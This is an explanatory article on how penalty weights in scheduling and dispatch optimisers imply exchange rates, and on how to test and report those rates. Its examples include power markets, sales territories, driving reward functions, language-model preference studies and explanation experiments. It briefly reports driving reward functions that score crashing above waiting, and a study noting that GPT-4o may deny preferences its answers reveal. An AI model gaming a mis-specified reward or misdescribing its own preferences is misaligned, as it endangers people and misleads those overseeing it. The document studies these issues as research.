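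AEMO also runs a separate market in Western Australia, where it changed the penalties three times in five weeks. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* records that on 30 October 2025 it changed six penalties to stop the solver from breaking certain safety limits. On 5 November it changed three others because the solver was switching off plant that should have kept running. On 4 December it adjusted two of those three again and returned four of the original six to their old values, to fix rarer cases of the same problem. AEMO doesn't blame the first change for the later problems, but the sequence suggests that a penalty is hard to judge alone, and that an analyst who changes one should solve the model again and check every limit.

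### Charges per incident

A penalty can also be a fixed charge for breaking a limit, like the workshop's $500 for more than ten late orders. Suppose the call centre's model charges $300 if regular staff work more than 60 hours. Going one hour over would save only $10, but going 40 hours over would save $400, which is more than the charge, so the solver does that. The charge stays at $300 however far over the limit the hours go.

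The threshold for this kind of penalty is therefore $400, the cost of the whole rule, and it cannot be worked out from the shadow price of $10. Dividing $300 by 40 hours gives $7.50 an hour, but that rate applies only to this plan.

The report also has to define what counts as an incident. If the model charged $50 for each employee who worked past the limit, and five employees could cover the 40 hours, the total penalty would be $250. The solver would break the limit, and it could minimise the penalty by giving the extra hours to as few people as possible.

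After each quarter, Western Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, has to publish the number, frequency and type of constraints it relaxed. It counts a constraint once for each interval in which it was relaxed, so longer violations add more to the count, but the count doesn't show how many megawatts were involved. An analyst reporting on a roster could list how many times each limit was broken, for how many hours in total, and who was affected. For a priority penalty, this list is much more useful than the dollar total.

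### Very large constants

If a penalty of $11,000 is enough to enforce the limit, raising it to $1 billion can make the solver less accurate at comparing the costs people care about, because solvers work with limited precision.

Many solvers treat a limit as kept if the violation is smaller than a tolerance such as a millionth of an hour. With a penalty of $1 billion an hour, a violation of that size is worth $1,000 in the objective. A rounding error that no employee would notice could then outweigh a real difference in wages. Computers usually store these numbers to about 16 significant digits, so once the penalties reach $100 quadrillion, adding a dollar of wages doesn't change the stored total.

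Much smaller penalties can cause trouble if the plan has to break the limit. For the weekend when the agency has only 30 hours to sell, suppose that staff work in whole shifts and that the solver may stop within 1% of the best total. With a penalty of $11,000, the best total is $112,300, so the solver may stop at a plan that is about $1,100 worse, which is nearly half the wage bill. If the penalty is $11, the best total is $2,410 and the plan can be only about $24 worse.

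AEMO accepts a weaker order of priority in one case to avoid large factors. For generators under mandatory restrictions, it left the combined effect of the standby services out of the calculation "to keep the CVP [penalty] values small", arguing that such restrictions are rare and unlikely to coincide with the conflict. PJM lowered its day-ahead penalty for six limits from $30,000 to $2,000 in January 2026 because they made it difficult to reach a valid solution. The notice, PJM (2026), doesn't specify whether the difficulty was numerical.

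A safer way to choose a priority penalty is to solve the model with a hard limit first, find the threshold and set the penalty moderately above it. When PJM adjusts a penalty factor, it typically adds a buffer of 25% to the cost of the generator that can relieve the line. At the call centre, the same buffer would give a penalty of $12.50, which would still enforce the limit if the agency's rate rose to $32, but not if it rose to $33. The manager could choose a penalty of a few hundred dollars to cover any rate the agency is likely to charge. If she wants the limit to hold at any price, she should make it a hard constraint or rank it above cost.

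## Checking the stated rates against the plans the optimiser picks

The workshop's objective counts each late order as $400. Suppose only three plans satisfy the hard constraints this week, and the staff are equally happy with all of them. The table shows each plan's cost plus the dollar value of its late orders, at four possible rates.

| Plan | Cost | Late orders | Total at $80 | Total at $100 | Total at $120 | Total at $400 |
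|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $1,000 | 10 | $1,800 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $5,000 |
| Middle | $1,600 | 5 | $2,000 | $2,100 | $2,200 | $3,600 |
| Punctual | $2,000 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The solver picks the plan with the lowest total, which is the cheap plan at any rate below $100 and the punctual plan at any rate above it. At $400 it picks the punctual plan, as it would at $101 or $10,000. If the manager argues the rate down to $150, the formula changes but the plan stays the same, so customers notice no difference. If she argues it down to $99, the solver switches to the cheap plan and ten orders are late.

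The chosen plan alone shows only a range for the rate, as with the clinic's eight-hour agency shifts. The rate is at least $100 if the optimiser picks the punctual plan and at most $100 if it picks the cheap one.

A correct rate can also have no effect if a hard constraint already rules out late orders, or the wrong effect if the code applies the weight to the wrong column. The analyst can find both problems by changing the weight and solving again, but not by reading the coefficient.

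### Solving again with different weights

The analyst changes one weight and keeps the data, the constraints and the other weights fixed. After each run she records the cost, the number of late orders and the result for every other goal in its natural units. The objective's total is not useful for comparing runs, because it changes with the weight even when the plan stays the same.

Two runs with extreme weights on late orders show how much the weight can change the plan. The solver returns the cheap plan when the weight is tiny and the punctual plan when it is very large. If both runs had returned the same plan, the weight would have had no effect this week, and there would be no need to debate it yet.

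She can then calculate the rate at which the optimiser switches plans. The punctual plan costs $1,000 more and avoids ten late orders, so the two plans tie at $100 per late order, where each totals $2,000. She solves again at that rate. If no plan totals less than $2,000, no other plan can be strictly the best at any rate. If the middle plan had cost $1,400, its total would have been $1,900, and she would have repeated the calculation between it and each of the other two plans. The optimiser would then pick the cheap plan below $80, the middle plan between $80 and $120, and the punctual plan above $120.

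The results also have to move in the right direction. Suppose plan P is best at rate w and plan Q is best at a higher rate w′. With c for cost and n for late orders,

c(P) + w·n(P) ≤ c(Q) + w·n(Q)

c(Q) + w′·n(Q) ≤ c(P) + w′·n(P)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs gives (w′ − w)(n(Q) − n(P)) ≤ 0, so Q can't have more late orders than P. If late orders rise when their weight rises, the code has an error or the solver stopped before it reached the best plan. Stopping early can also make it harder to find the rate at which the solver switches plans. At a rate of $96 the two plans' totals are only $40 apart, so a solver allowed to stop at a 5% gap could return either.

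Recording every goal matters because changing the weight on late orders also changes their exchange rate with satisfaction, not just with money. Suppose the analyst raises the rate from $400 to $500 per late order, and the new plan has two fewer late orders, the same cost and 22 more lost satisfaction points. At $40 a point, that loss counts as $880, so avoiding two late orders justifies it at $500 each ($1,000) but not at $400 each ($800). A table with only dollars and late orders would show the improvement but not the loss of staff satisfaction.

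Flip points depend on the week's orders and prices, so one week's results are weak evidence about the next week's. Running the test on several past weeks, including a bad one, shows more reliably when the rate matters.

### Plans that no weight selects

The optimiser never picks the middle plan, because that plan beats the cheap plan only if avoiding a late order is worth more than $120, and beats the punctual plan only if it is worth less than $80. The middle plan is still on the Pareto frontier, and a manager could sensibly prefer it.

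On a graph of cost against late orders, the straight line from the cheap plan to the punctual plan passes through $1,500 at five late orders. The middle plan has five late orders but costs $1,600, so it lies above the line. Minimising a weighted sum can't select a plan above such a line. The clinic's 12-hour agency contract also lay above such a line.

The analyst finds such plans by replacing the weight with a cap on late orders. The cheapest plan with at most nine late orders is the middle one, and the cheapest with at most four is the punctual one. Charging for the square of the number of late orders can also select the middle plan. At $10 times the square, the totals are $2,000 for the cheap plan, $1,850 for the middle plan and $2,000 for the punctual plan. Any coefficient between $8 and $16 selects the middle plan.

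If the manager chooses the middle plan by hand, no single rate describes her choice. She paid $600 to avoid five late orders, so she values avoiding them at $120 or more each. She declined to pay another $400 to avoid the other five, so she values avoiding those at $80 or less each. The two figures are compatible if she thinks each additional late order is worse than the last. If an analyst shows her only the plans from a sweep of weights, the plan she wants will not be among them.

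### Sales territories at Databricks

*Tradeoff-Aware Territory Design* (Wang and Turiel, 2026) describes how the software company Databricks uses this kind of re-solving to divide its business customers among its salespeople. The company wants to assign salespeople to its most valuable customers, spread opportunity evenly among the salespeople, and have few customers lose a salesperson they know. Planners vary the weights on these goals, solve again and compare the plans.

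The unit of account is a score called account value, which combines a customer's past performance, long-term potential, likelihood of near-term growth, strategic fit and engagement. Wang and Turiel chose it over short-term dollars so that long-term potential would count. But the score is a weighted formula, adjusted to suit the company's priorities, so an inventory of the system's weights would have to include the score's own weights.

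The system also needs an estimate of how much usage is lost when a customer changes seller. Wang and Turiel took customers who had changed seller in a past planning round and estimated how much they would have used the company's products if they had kept the old one. They based this estimate on customers who did keep their seller, matched on spending, recent usage and length of relationship. The loss is the estimated usage minus the actual usage. As a check, they applied the method to customers who had kept their seller, where the true effect is zero, and used the result to correct the estimate.

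Across thousands of accounts, usage over the following year was lower than the estimate by a statistically significant amount. The shortfall was roughly three times as large for fast-growing accounts as for established ones. The optimiser therefore applies different penalties for changing the seller on different kinds of account, and a report that gave a single average would be wrong for most accounts.

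The estimate is observational, and Wang and Turiel treat it as a guide to the direction of the effect. Companies don't reassign sellers at random. If managers tend to move accounts they already expect to shrink, some of the decline would have happened anyway and the estimate is too high. The correction removes trends that affect all customers, but not this selection. A seller who takes on a new account may also neglect an old one, which would lower usage among the customers used for comparison.

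Even a perfect estimate wouldn't determine the exchange rate, because the objective weights account value and the avoided loss from keeping a seller separately. If the weight on avoided loss is twice the weight on account value, the optimiser gives up two points of account value to avoid an expected loss of one point.

Wang and Turiel tested five settings of the weights on data from a past planning round:

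| Setting | Reduction in imbalance | Reassignment compared with the selected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity heavier | 34% | 46% less |
| Continuity heavy | 71% | 10% less |
| Selected for production | 94% | – |
| Balance heavy | 95% | 10% more |
| Balance heavier | 95% | 19% more |

The reduction is relative to the plan the company actually used. Going from the selected plan to the most balanced one requires 19% more reassignment and adds about one point of balance, or slightly less according to Wang and Turiel. A planner who doesn't know the weights can still see from this table that the last step adds too little balance to justify the extra reassignment.

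The selected plan still gives little information about the exact rate the planners hold. Suppose only balance and reassignment matter, and 1% more reassignment offsets a fixed number of points of balance. The selected plan beats the "continuity heavier" plan if that number is below 1.3, because it gains 60 points for 46% more reassignment. It beats the "balance heavy" plan if the number is above roughly 0.1. Any rate between these two bounds is consistent with the choice, and the upper bound is about thirteen times the lower.

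On the same two measures, no fixed rate would select the "continuity heavy" plan. Moving to it from "continuity heavier" gains about one point of balance for each 1% of reassignment, and moving from it to the selected plan gains 2.3 points for each 1%, so any rate that justifies the first move also justifies the second. The system probably returned this plan because its objective includes other goals and penalises each change of seller by a different amount, though a solver that stopped early could also have returned it.

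People also edit the plans before the company adopts them. In the test on past data, the optimiser's plan improved compliance with the assignment rules by 78%. In the latest real planning round, the adopted plan improved compliance by 17% and balance by 7% compared with the previous round. Wang and Turiel attribute the smaller gain to sales leaders' edits, although other conditions may also have changed between rounds. The objective rewards keeping those edits the next time the solver runs, and the weight on that reward sets how much account value the optimiser gives up to respect a leader's decision. An analyst checking such a system should compare the stated rates with both the solver's plan and the adopted one.

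### Testing whole outcomes: self-driving cars

Coefficients are especially hard to interpret when small amounts add up over time. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a *reward function* sets the reward for each step. Suppose a driving program earns one point per metre and loses 100 points for a crash. On a 100-metre route, a car that crashes halfway finishes with −50 points, while a parked car gets zero. On a one-kilometre route with the same coefficients, a car that crashes halfway finishes with +400, so crashing scores better than staying parked.

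In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) compared the scores that reward functions give to whole trips. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine, they could estimate the total reward for a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They presumed that people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked.

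One of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. Another, which came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that it would give 501 points for the crash on a one-kilometre route and zero for staying parked.

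The remaining two functions put the trips in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash each would tolerate. They looked for the indifference point, the probability of success p at which driving scores the same on average as staying parked. With G for the total reward,

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

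A probability per trip is hard to judge, so they converted it into distance:

kilometres per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The ratio p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is there because the crashing car covers half the route.

If success on a one-kilometre route scores +10, a crash scores −90 and staying parked scores 0, driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success is p = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9. This is nine successful trips for each crash, or 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 kilometres per collision, counting half a kilometre for the trip that ends in the crash. A car that crashed every ten kilometres would therefore score better than one that stayed parked.

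The score for staying parked matters as much as the penalty for crashing. If the designer deducts 50 points when the parked car runs out of time, driving breaks even at (−50 + 90) ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.67 successful trips per crash, or about 1.2 kilometres per collision. Driving now breaks even at a crash rate about eight times as high, even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

This happened in one of the two functions that had the right order, the one Isele and colleagues had designed for crossing junctions. It gave 1 point for getting across and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Although the collision penalty was ten times the reward for crossing, a car that waited out the 20-second limit lost a whole point, and the route was only about 20 metres long. Knox and colleagues put the break-even point at 0.11 kilometres per collision.

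The strictest of the nine functions broke even at about one kilometre per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, the increase in risk they assumed for drivers over the alcohol limit. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still break even under the strictest function, so none of the nine required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. In the worked example, the break-even rate would match the teenager's crash rate if the crash score were around −20,000.

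These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, route lengths and time limits, many of which Knox and colleagues had to get by writing to the papers' authors. Knox and colleagues also left out *discounting*, which gives later rewards less weight, although most of the papers used it in training. They expect the overall result to hold under other reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 2,000 would still be large after sizeable errors. The comparison with human drivers is rougher, since it uses only collisions reported to the police. None of these figures measure how the trained cars drove, because a program can fail to find the behaviour its reward function scores highest.

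Knox and colleagues consider an objection based on how these programs learn. Early in training, a program crashes often. With a realistic crash penalty, it may learn to stay parked, which is the right choice given how badly it drives but prevents it from improving. A low penalty may therefore be necessary for it to practise.

They reply that developers can start from a program that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They add that the penalty needed to discourage crashes without stopping the car from driving depends on how well the program drives at that moment, so it can't also be a fixed measure of how bad a crash is. That seems right about what the number means, but their paper leaves open whether the remedy works in practice and lists a demonstration as future research. An analyst who finds a low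 penalty in such a system should check whether it is the final value or a temporary one used in training.

Trial and error may explain why the penalties are so low. For eight of the papers, the researchers told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their reward functions by adjusting weights or goals until the program learned to drive acceptably. That process tests how the program behaves with those weights in one setting and with one learning method, but not whether anyone would accept the collision rate that the weights imply.

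In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) repeat the warning about cars that crash rather than wait, and call for a framework to validate reward functions. They observe that a collision penalty set by hand is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. Converting the penalty into kilometres per collision addresses this difficulty.

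Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, argue that better weights can reduce the problem but not fully solve it, because a penalty that applies only at collision ignores the risky driving that leads up to it. Their reward function penalises a car for getting too close to other vehicles but not for running out of time. They rank the goals in levels, but they use the ranking only to set weights in a sum, so the goals in that sum still have finite exchange rates. Progress ranks near the top because a car given too little reward for it may learn never to move.

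In simulated junctions without traffic lights, this design cut collisions by 21% on average compared with baseline reward functions. This is evidence about how the trained cars drove in these tests, but it doesn't replace the calculation in kilometres, because a reward function can reduce collisions and still have a break-even point that is far too lenient.

### Inferring rates when the weights are hidden

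When nobody outside the vendor can read the formula, an analyst can still collect the system's decisions and turn each one into a limit on the rate. Suppose a scheduling product spent $300 one week to avoid five late orders, which implies a rate of at least $60 per late order. In another week it rejected an option to avoid five for $450, which implies at most $90. If nothing else in the objective differed between the options, the rate is between $60 and $90. If the product then rejects an option to avoid five late orders for $200, the implied ceiling of $40 contradicts the floor of $60. Either the rate changed or some other goal affected the decisions.

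Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, apply this reasoning to public policy. A programme may prioritise one person over another because the first would benefit more, or because it gives the first person's benefit more weight. To separate these two reasons, they estimate how much each person gains from the aid, then look for the weights on people and outcomes that are consistent with who received it.

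Suppose a programme gives the same priority to a household that would gain $30 a month in one village and a household that would gain $20 in another. A dollar of gain in the first village then counts two-thirds as much as a dollar in the second, even if the first village gets most of the places. Björkegren and colleagues report a similar case in PROGRESA, Mexico's anti-poverty programme. It gave priority to indigenous households, but they also benefited more from the aid. When the analysis accounts for this larger benefit, the implied weight on their welfare is lower than for other households.

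The inference depends on how accurate the estimated benefits are. An official who never saw such estimates may have chosen households for their poverty alone. The implied weight would then describe the rule's effect rather than the official's beliefs. Similarly, we can infer from a scheduling product's past decisions which rates would have produced them, but not whether anyone intended those rates.

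Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred exchange rates from language models' answers to hypothetical questions. They described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the observed frequencies:

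probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a larger difference in utility into a probability closer to 1.

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve, utility = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. Two quantities of different goods trade evenly when their utilities are equal. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they reported that about ten lives in the United States traded for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

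*Utility Engineering* tested whether the answers stayed the same when the language, spelling, phrasing or option labels changed, or when the question appeared in the middle of a long programming task. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings of outcomes stayed highly correlated. But this is weaker evidence that the exchange rates are stable, because a rate can change a lot while the ranking changes little. Suppose the utility of N units of a good is a ln N + b. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. A rate of ten corresponds to an exponent of about 2.3, and a drop to 1.6 would halve the rate to about five, perhaps without changing the order of many outcomes. If the goods have different values of a, the rate also depends on how many lives the question mentions.

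The forced choice is another weakness, since a model can't answer that two lives are worth the same. When the options were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the answers over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other answers.

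That evidence supports their interpretation for close calls. It also shows that a call can be close over a wide range of values, since these answers place the car's value only between $1,000 and $10,000. It doesn't rule out that the format shapes some answers, as the order of the options did in Boresta and colleagues' emergency-department study.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option slightly more than 60% of the time. A rate inferred from hypothetical questions is therefore an uncertain guide to the same model's free-text answers, and even weaker evidence of the weights it would write into a scheduling program.

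## Writing the rates so that stakeholders understand them

The analyst at the workshop has worked out that one point of satisfaction counts as $40, and she has checked the figure against the solver's plans. If she pins "a point is worth $40" to the noticeboard, the staff won't know whose point it means, whether the $40 covers a week or a year, who chose it, or whether it had any effect on their shifts. A complete statement has six parts:

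- the two goals in natural units, including whose outcomes they are and what period they cover
- the rate between them
- the range over which the rate holds
- the source of the number
- its purpose, which may be to value something or only to put one goal ahead of another
- one decision that would have gone differently at another rate

Each reported rate needs two ranges. The first is the range of amounts it applies to, because the rate may change with the amount, as it does under a squared penalty. The second is the range of rates over which the plan may stay the same, because staff who want a different plan need to know where that range ends.

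The wording shouldn't imply a judgement that nobody made. "We value your satisfaction at $40 a point" implies that management chose that value, which is false if a language model filled in the weight. The phrase "counts as $40 in this plan" is true however the weight was set. Whole dollars are precise enough, since a figure like $39.87 looks more exact but leads to the same plan.

### A sample report

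The page below is for a fictional week in which the chosen plan costs $6,000, loses 20 satisfaction points and ships three orders late.

> Trade-offs in the shift plan, week of 12 October
>
> In this plan, one satisfaction point lost by one worker counts as $40 of this week's spending. The plan therefore spends $300 to avoid a 5 a.m. start on Monday, which would have lost the staff 10 points, but doesn't spend $400 to move Saturday's stocktake, which would have saved them 8. A language model chose the $40 figure, and nobody at the workshop has approved it.

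| | One satisfaction point | One late order |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as | $40 | $400 |
| Does the rate change with the amount? | No | No |
| Same plan at any rate from | $30 to $50 | $250 to $600 |
| Source of the number | Language model (the request said "keep the staff happy") | Language model (the request said "avoid late orders") |
| Purpose | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| What the plan pays for | No 5 a.m. start ($300 for 10 points) | A courier for one order ($250) |
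| What it doesn't pay for | Moving the stocktake ($400 for 8 points) | Sunday overtime for one order ($600) |

> Please send questions and objections to the planning office by Friday.

The bands come from the last two rows of the table. Avoiding the early start costs $30 a point, and moving the stocktake costs $50 a point. If the rate is between $30 and $50, the solver avoids the early start and leaves the stocktake on Saturday. The analyst confirms each band by solving again at both ends, with the other rate fixed.

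If somebody later confirms that a number is a priority penalty, like the call centre's $11,000 an hour, the opening sentence should state the priority and leave out the dollar figure.

### Choosing the unit

The same rate can look small or large depending on how many people and weeks the sentence covers:

| One point lost by | Counts as |
|---|---|
| One worker in one week | $40 |
| Each of the 25 workers in one week | $1,000 |
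| One worker in every week of a year | $2,080 |
| Each of the 25 workers in every week of a year | $52,000 |

The headline should state the rate at the scale of the decision. The solver assigns individual workers to shifts one week at a time, so the workshop's report should use one worker and one week. A yearly total may help an owner setting a budget, but it adds up 1,300 separate points, and no weekly plan trades that many at once. Multiplying the rate up to a yearly total also works only if the rate is constant.

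Rates stated in money suit a manager with a budget. The staff on the packing line may find it easier to judge a rate that equates one late order with ten of their points, because they deal with both. Some people will refuse to put a price on certain goals.

Experiments on shopping suggest that the unit affects which concerns people think of. Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues (2017), in *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture*, asked Americans to choose between pairs of cars, one cheaper to buy and the other using less fuel. The researchers described fuel use as a yearly fuel cost, as gallons per 100 miles or as a greenhouse gas rating from 1 to 10. A shopper who knows one of these measures can roughly work out the others.

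In the first experiment, with 320 people, those who saw the greenhouse rating reported thinking more about the environment (2.95 against 1.81 on a five-point scale) and less about cost (3.78 against 4.20) than those who didn't. People with stronger environmental values chose the efficient car more often, but only if they had seen the rating.

In the second experiment, 761 people each made a single choice in which the efficient car cost $1,425 more over five years, fuel included. Everyone saw the yearly fuel cost. People who also saw the greenhouse rating were more likely to choose the efficient car than people who also saw gallons per 100 miles, although both groups understood the link between fuel cost and emissions equally well.

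In the third experiment, with 606 people, the unit stopped mattering when participants first answered questions about their environmental values or watched a short lesson on how fuel cost relates to emissions. Their choices then followed their values even if they saw only dollars. Ungemach and colleagues conclude that a unit can remind people of something they already care about and show them which option serves it. In a related study of air conditioners, replacing a technical label with "Environmental Rating" was enough to bring people's choices closer to their values.

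These participants were shopping for themselves, whereas the workshop's staff are judging a rate that somebody else's software applies to them. The experiments therefore can't show which unit a report should use, but they are a good reason not to rely on dollars alone. A worker may think mainly of the wage bill when she reads "$40" and of her family when she reads "a cancelled day off".

Adding more units can also bias readers. In the first experiment, people chose the efficient car more often when they saw two measures of fuel use instead of one, whichever measures they were. A report that described the staff's loss in three ways and the cost in one could similarly lead readers to give the staff's loss more weight. Ungemach and colleagues recommend the smallest set of measures that covers the audience's main concerns. For the workshop, dollars and one everyday unit for the staff would probably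 be enough.

### Describing a point that has no standard meaning

A satisfaction point has no meaning outside the workshop's own survey, so the analyst has to find out what leads workers to give lower scores. Suppose the survey records show that workers usually take off one point for an hour of unplanned overtime and four for a cancelled day off. At $40 a point, the hour of overtime counts as $40 and the cancelled day off as $160. Workers who had no opinion about the value of a point may have a strong opinion about whether $160 is the right figure for a cancelled day off.

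Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) faced this problem in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* with a robot that carries parcels through an office building. Its objective adds up travel time, expected collisions and "intrusiveness", a penalty for driving through private or semi-private areas. They argue that readers can't understand a total intrusiveness score, so their explanations count events instead, such as "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations". The workshop's report could likewise replace "20 lost points" with "two cancelled days off and 12 hours of unplanned overtime".

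Translating points into events also shows the exchange rates within the score. In this survey, one cancelled day off counts as much as four hours of overtime. A worker might accept $40 for an hour of overtime but think a cancelled day off should count for more than four times as much. In that case, the scoring needs to change rather than the weight.

People may also use the scale differently. If Ana withholds three marks for a late finish and Ben withholds one, her late finish counts as $120 and his as $40, so the solver will tend to give the late finishes to Ben. Ana may mind late finishes more, or she may just mark more harshly. The report should mention the difference, because the average doesn't show it.

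### Setting the plan beside an alternative

The sample report lists changes that the solver turned down because a reader can judge a rejected alternative without knowing anything about weights. Sukkerd and colleagues built their explanations around such alternatives. For each goal, their program looks for a plan that does better on that goal by capping it below its current level and solving again. If it finds one, it fills in a fixed template with the gains, the alternative plan and the losses. For the robot, the result would read roughly like this:

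> I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by taking this other route, but that would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra collisions.

A map shows the other route. If the two routes are equally intrusive, the statement implies that a collision counts as at least 12.5 minutes of travel, but the template has no blank for that figure.

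To test the explanations, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each of the remaining 99 received a set of dollar rates to adopt as their own preferences, such as $1 for each second of travel. They then judged whether each of three delivery routes was the best available at those rates. About half the routes were the best, and the researchers had computed the others from different, randomly chosen priorities. Everyone saw each route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 49 people in the control group saw only this information, while the 50 in the treatment group also saw the explanations, with one to three alternatives for each route.

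The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanations as without them (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). When the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, the odds were 0.36 times as high as when they matched (interval 0.19 to 0.70).

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these figures do not mean that 3.8 times as many people got the answer right. The statistical model that Sukkerd and colleagues fitted implies these chances for a typical participant and a typical question:

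| | Robot's priorities match | Robot's priorities differ |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at noticing that a route didn't fit their priorities, because they tended to accept whatever the robot proposed. They were about as confident in these cases as in the others. This matters for a report on an objective that a language model wrote, since its priorities may well differ from the reader's.

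The experiment tested explanations that offered a contrasting alternative, not explanations that stated the rates. Participants knew their own dollar rates but never saw the robot's. The explanations may have helped simply by giving participants a second route, which they could price at their own rates and compare with the first. Participants had also passed a test on applying such rates, so a typical workforce might do less well.

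A short search found no experiment that gave people a converted rate, such as $40 a point, and tested whether they understood it. The nearest work is on explaining the reward functions of robots and game-playing programs. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanation methods in scenarios of varying complexity. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants knew what a robot's reward function counted but had to infer the weights by watching it.

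*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes a study of 124 people who watched a program play a strategy game. Some saw bars showing the program's expected reward, broken down by type, some saw maps highlighting the parts of the game that its choices depended on, and some saw both. Only the combination improved understanding by a statistically significant amount. Readers may therefore need to see an optimiser's behaviour alongside numbers about its objective, which is another reason to include a decision in every statement of a rate.

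Until somebody tests stated rates directly, it seems sensible to put the rate and the alternative in the same statement: "Moving Saturday's stocktake would let two workers each keep a day off and would cost $400. In this plan, two days off count as $320, so the stocktake stays on Saturday." Readers who disagree can then dispute the $320, the $400 or the choice of alternative.

An explanation can also make people less inclined to complain without making the plan fairer. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, gave 207 computer science students plans that were deliberately very unfavourable to them. In one scenario, a shared storage depot had no room for the student's item, and the item stayed out whichever explanation the student read. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average desire to complain was 4.32 before any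 explanation. It was 4.11 among students who then read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", and 2.97 among those who read what other people would lose if the item were stored.

Some of that drop in complaints may be reasonable. In the study's running example, Alice's bed would displace Bob's, which he values twice as much as she values hers, so she may decide that her complaint is weak. But this comparison assumes that the objective's numbers are right, and the study did not test whether people would notice an objective that weighted somebody unfairly. Fewer complaints are therefore poor evidence that a rate is acceptable. The sentence on where the number came from should appear next to the explanation, so that readers know they can challenge the number as well as the plan.

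### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a solver's output into sentences like these and adapt them to each reader. Venkatachalam's supply-chain system does this for analysts, managers and executives. In its test scenario, one of five distribution centres was about to run out of stock. The solver moved 294 units between centres, and the language model's summary listed $394,734 in cost savings, or about $1,343 per unit moved.

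Most of that money is a shortage penalty. The summary compares the ordinary cost of holding stock with the cost in a simulation where the centre runs out and a penalty is added for the shortage. The "savings" are real only to the extent that the penalty reflects what a shortage would actually cost, and it may have been set only to give shortages priority. The language model was also instructed to report savings only where the simulated cost was higher than the actual one, so a week in which the transfers raised costs would not reduce the total. A manager who read "the plan avoids shortages whose penalty in the model is $394,734 more than the cost of holding the stock" would at least know to ask about the penalty.

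The case study's summary also doesn't explain how the centre recovers after the transfers of 294 units when the simulation has it 1,141 units short by the last week. The two numbers may cover different products or weeks. Venkatachalam had a second language model check the instructions the first had prepared, but reports no test of whether the summaries were accurate or whether planners understood them.

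Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, did measure accuracy. Their system answers questions about an existing optimisation model. For most types of question, the language model picks a ready-made function and specifies which part of the optimisation model to use. The function does the calculation, and the language model puts the result into words. For questions about why the solver didn't choose some other plan, the language model writes its own code, because users can ask about any alternative.

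Twenty-nine people with experience in optimisation helped to write 172 questions and answers about 24 models. Chen and colleagues then removed the ready-made functions to see how the language models would do with only their own code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of OpenAI's models from 2025:

| Type of question | GPT-4.1, with functions | GPT-4.1, own code | o3, with functions | o3, own code |
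|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is no plan feasible? | 89.7 | 0.0 | 89.7 | 33.3 |
| What value does the plan give this item? | 94.9 | 56.4 | 97.4 | 84.6 |
| How sensitive is the result to this limit? | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| What if this number changed by a given amount? | 84.6 | 82.1 | 87.2 | 92.3 |
| Why not this other plan? | – | 62.2 | – | 78.4 |

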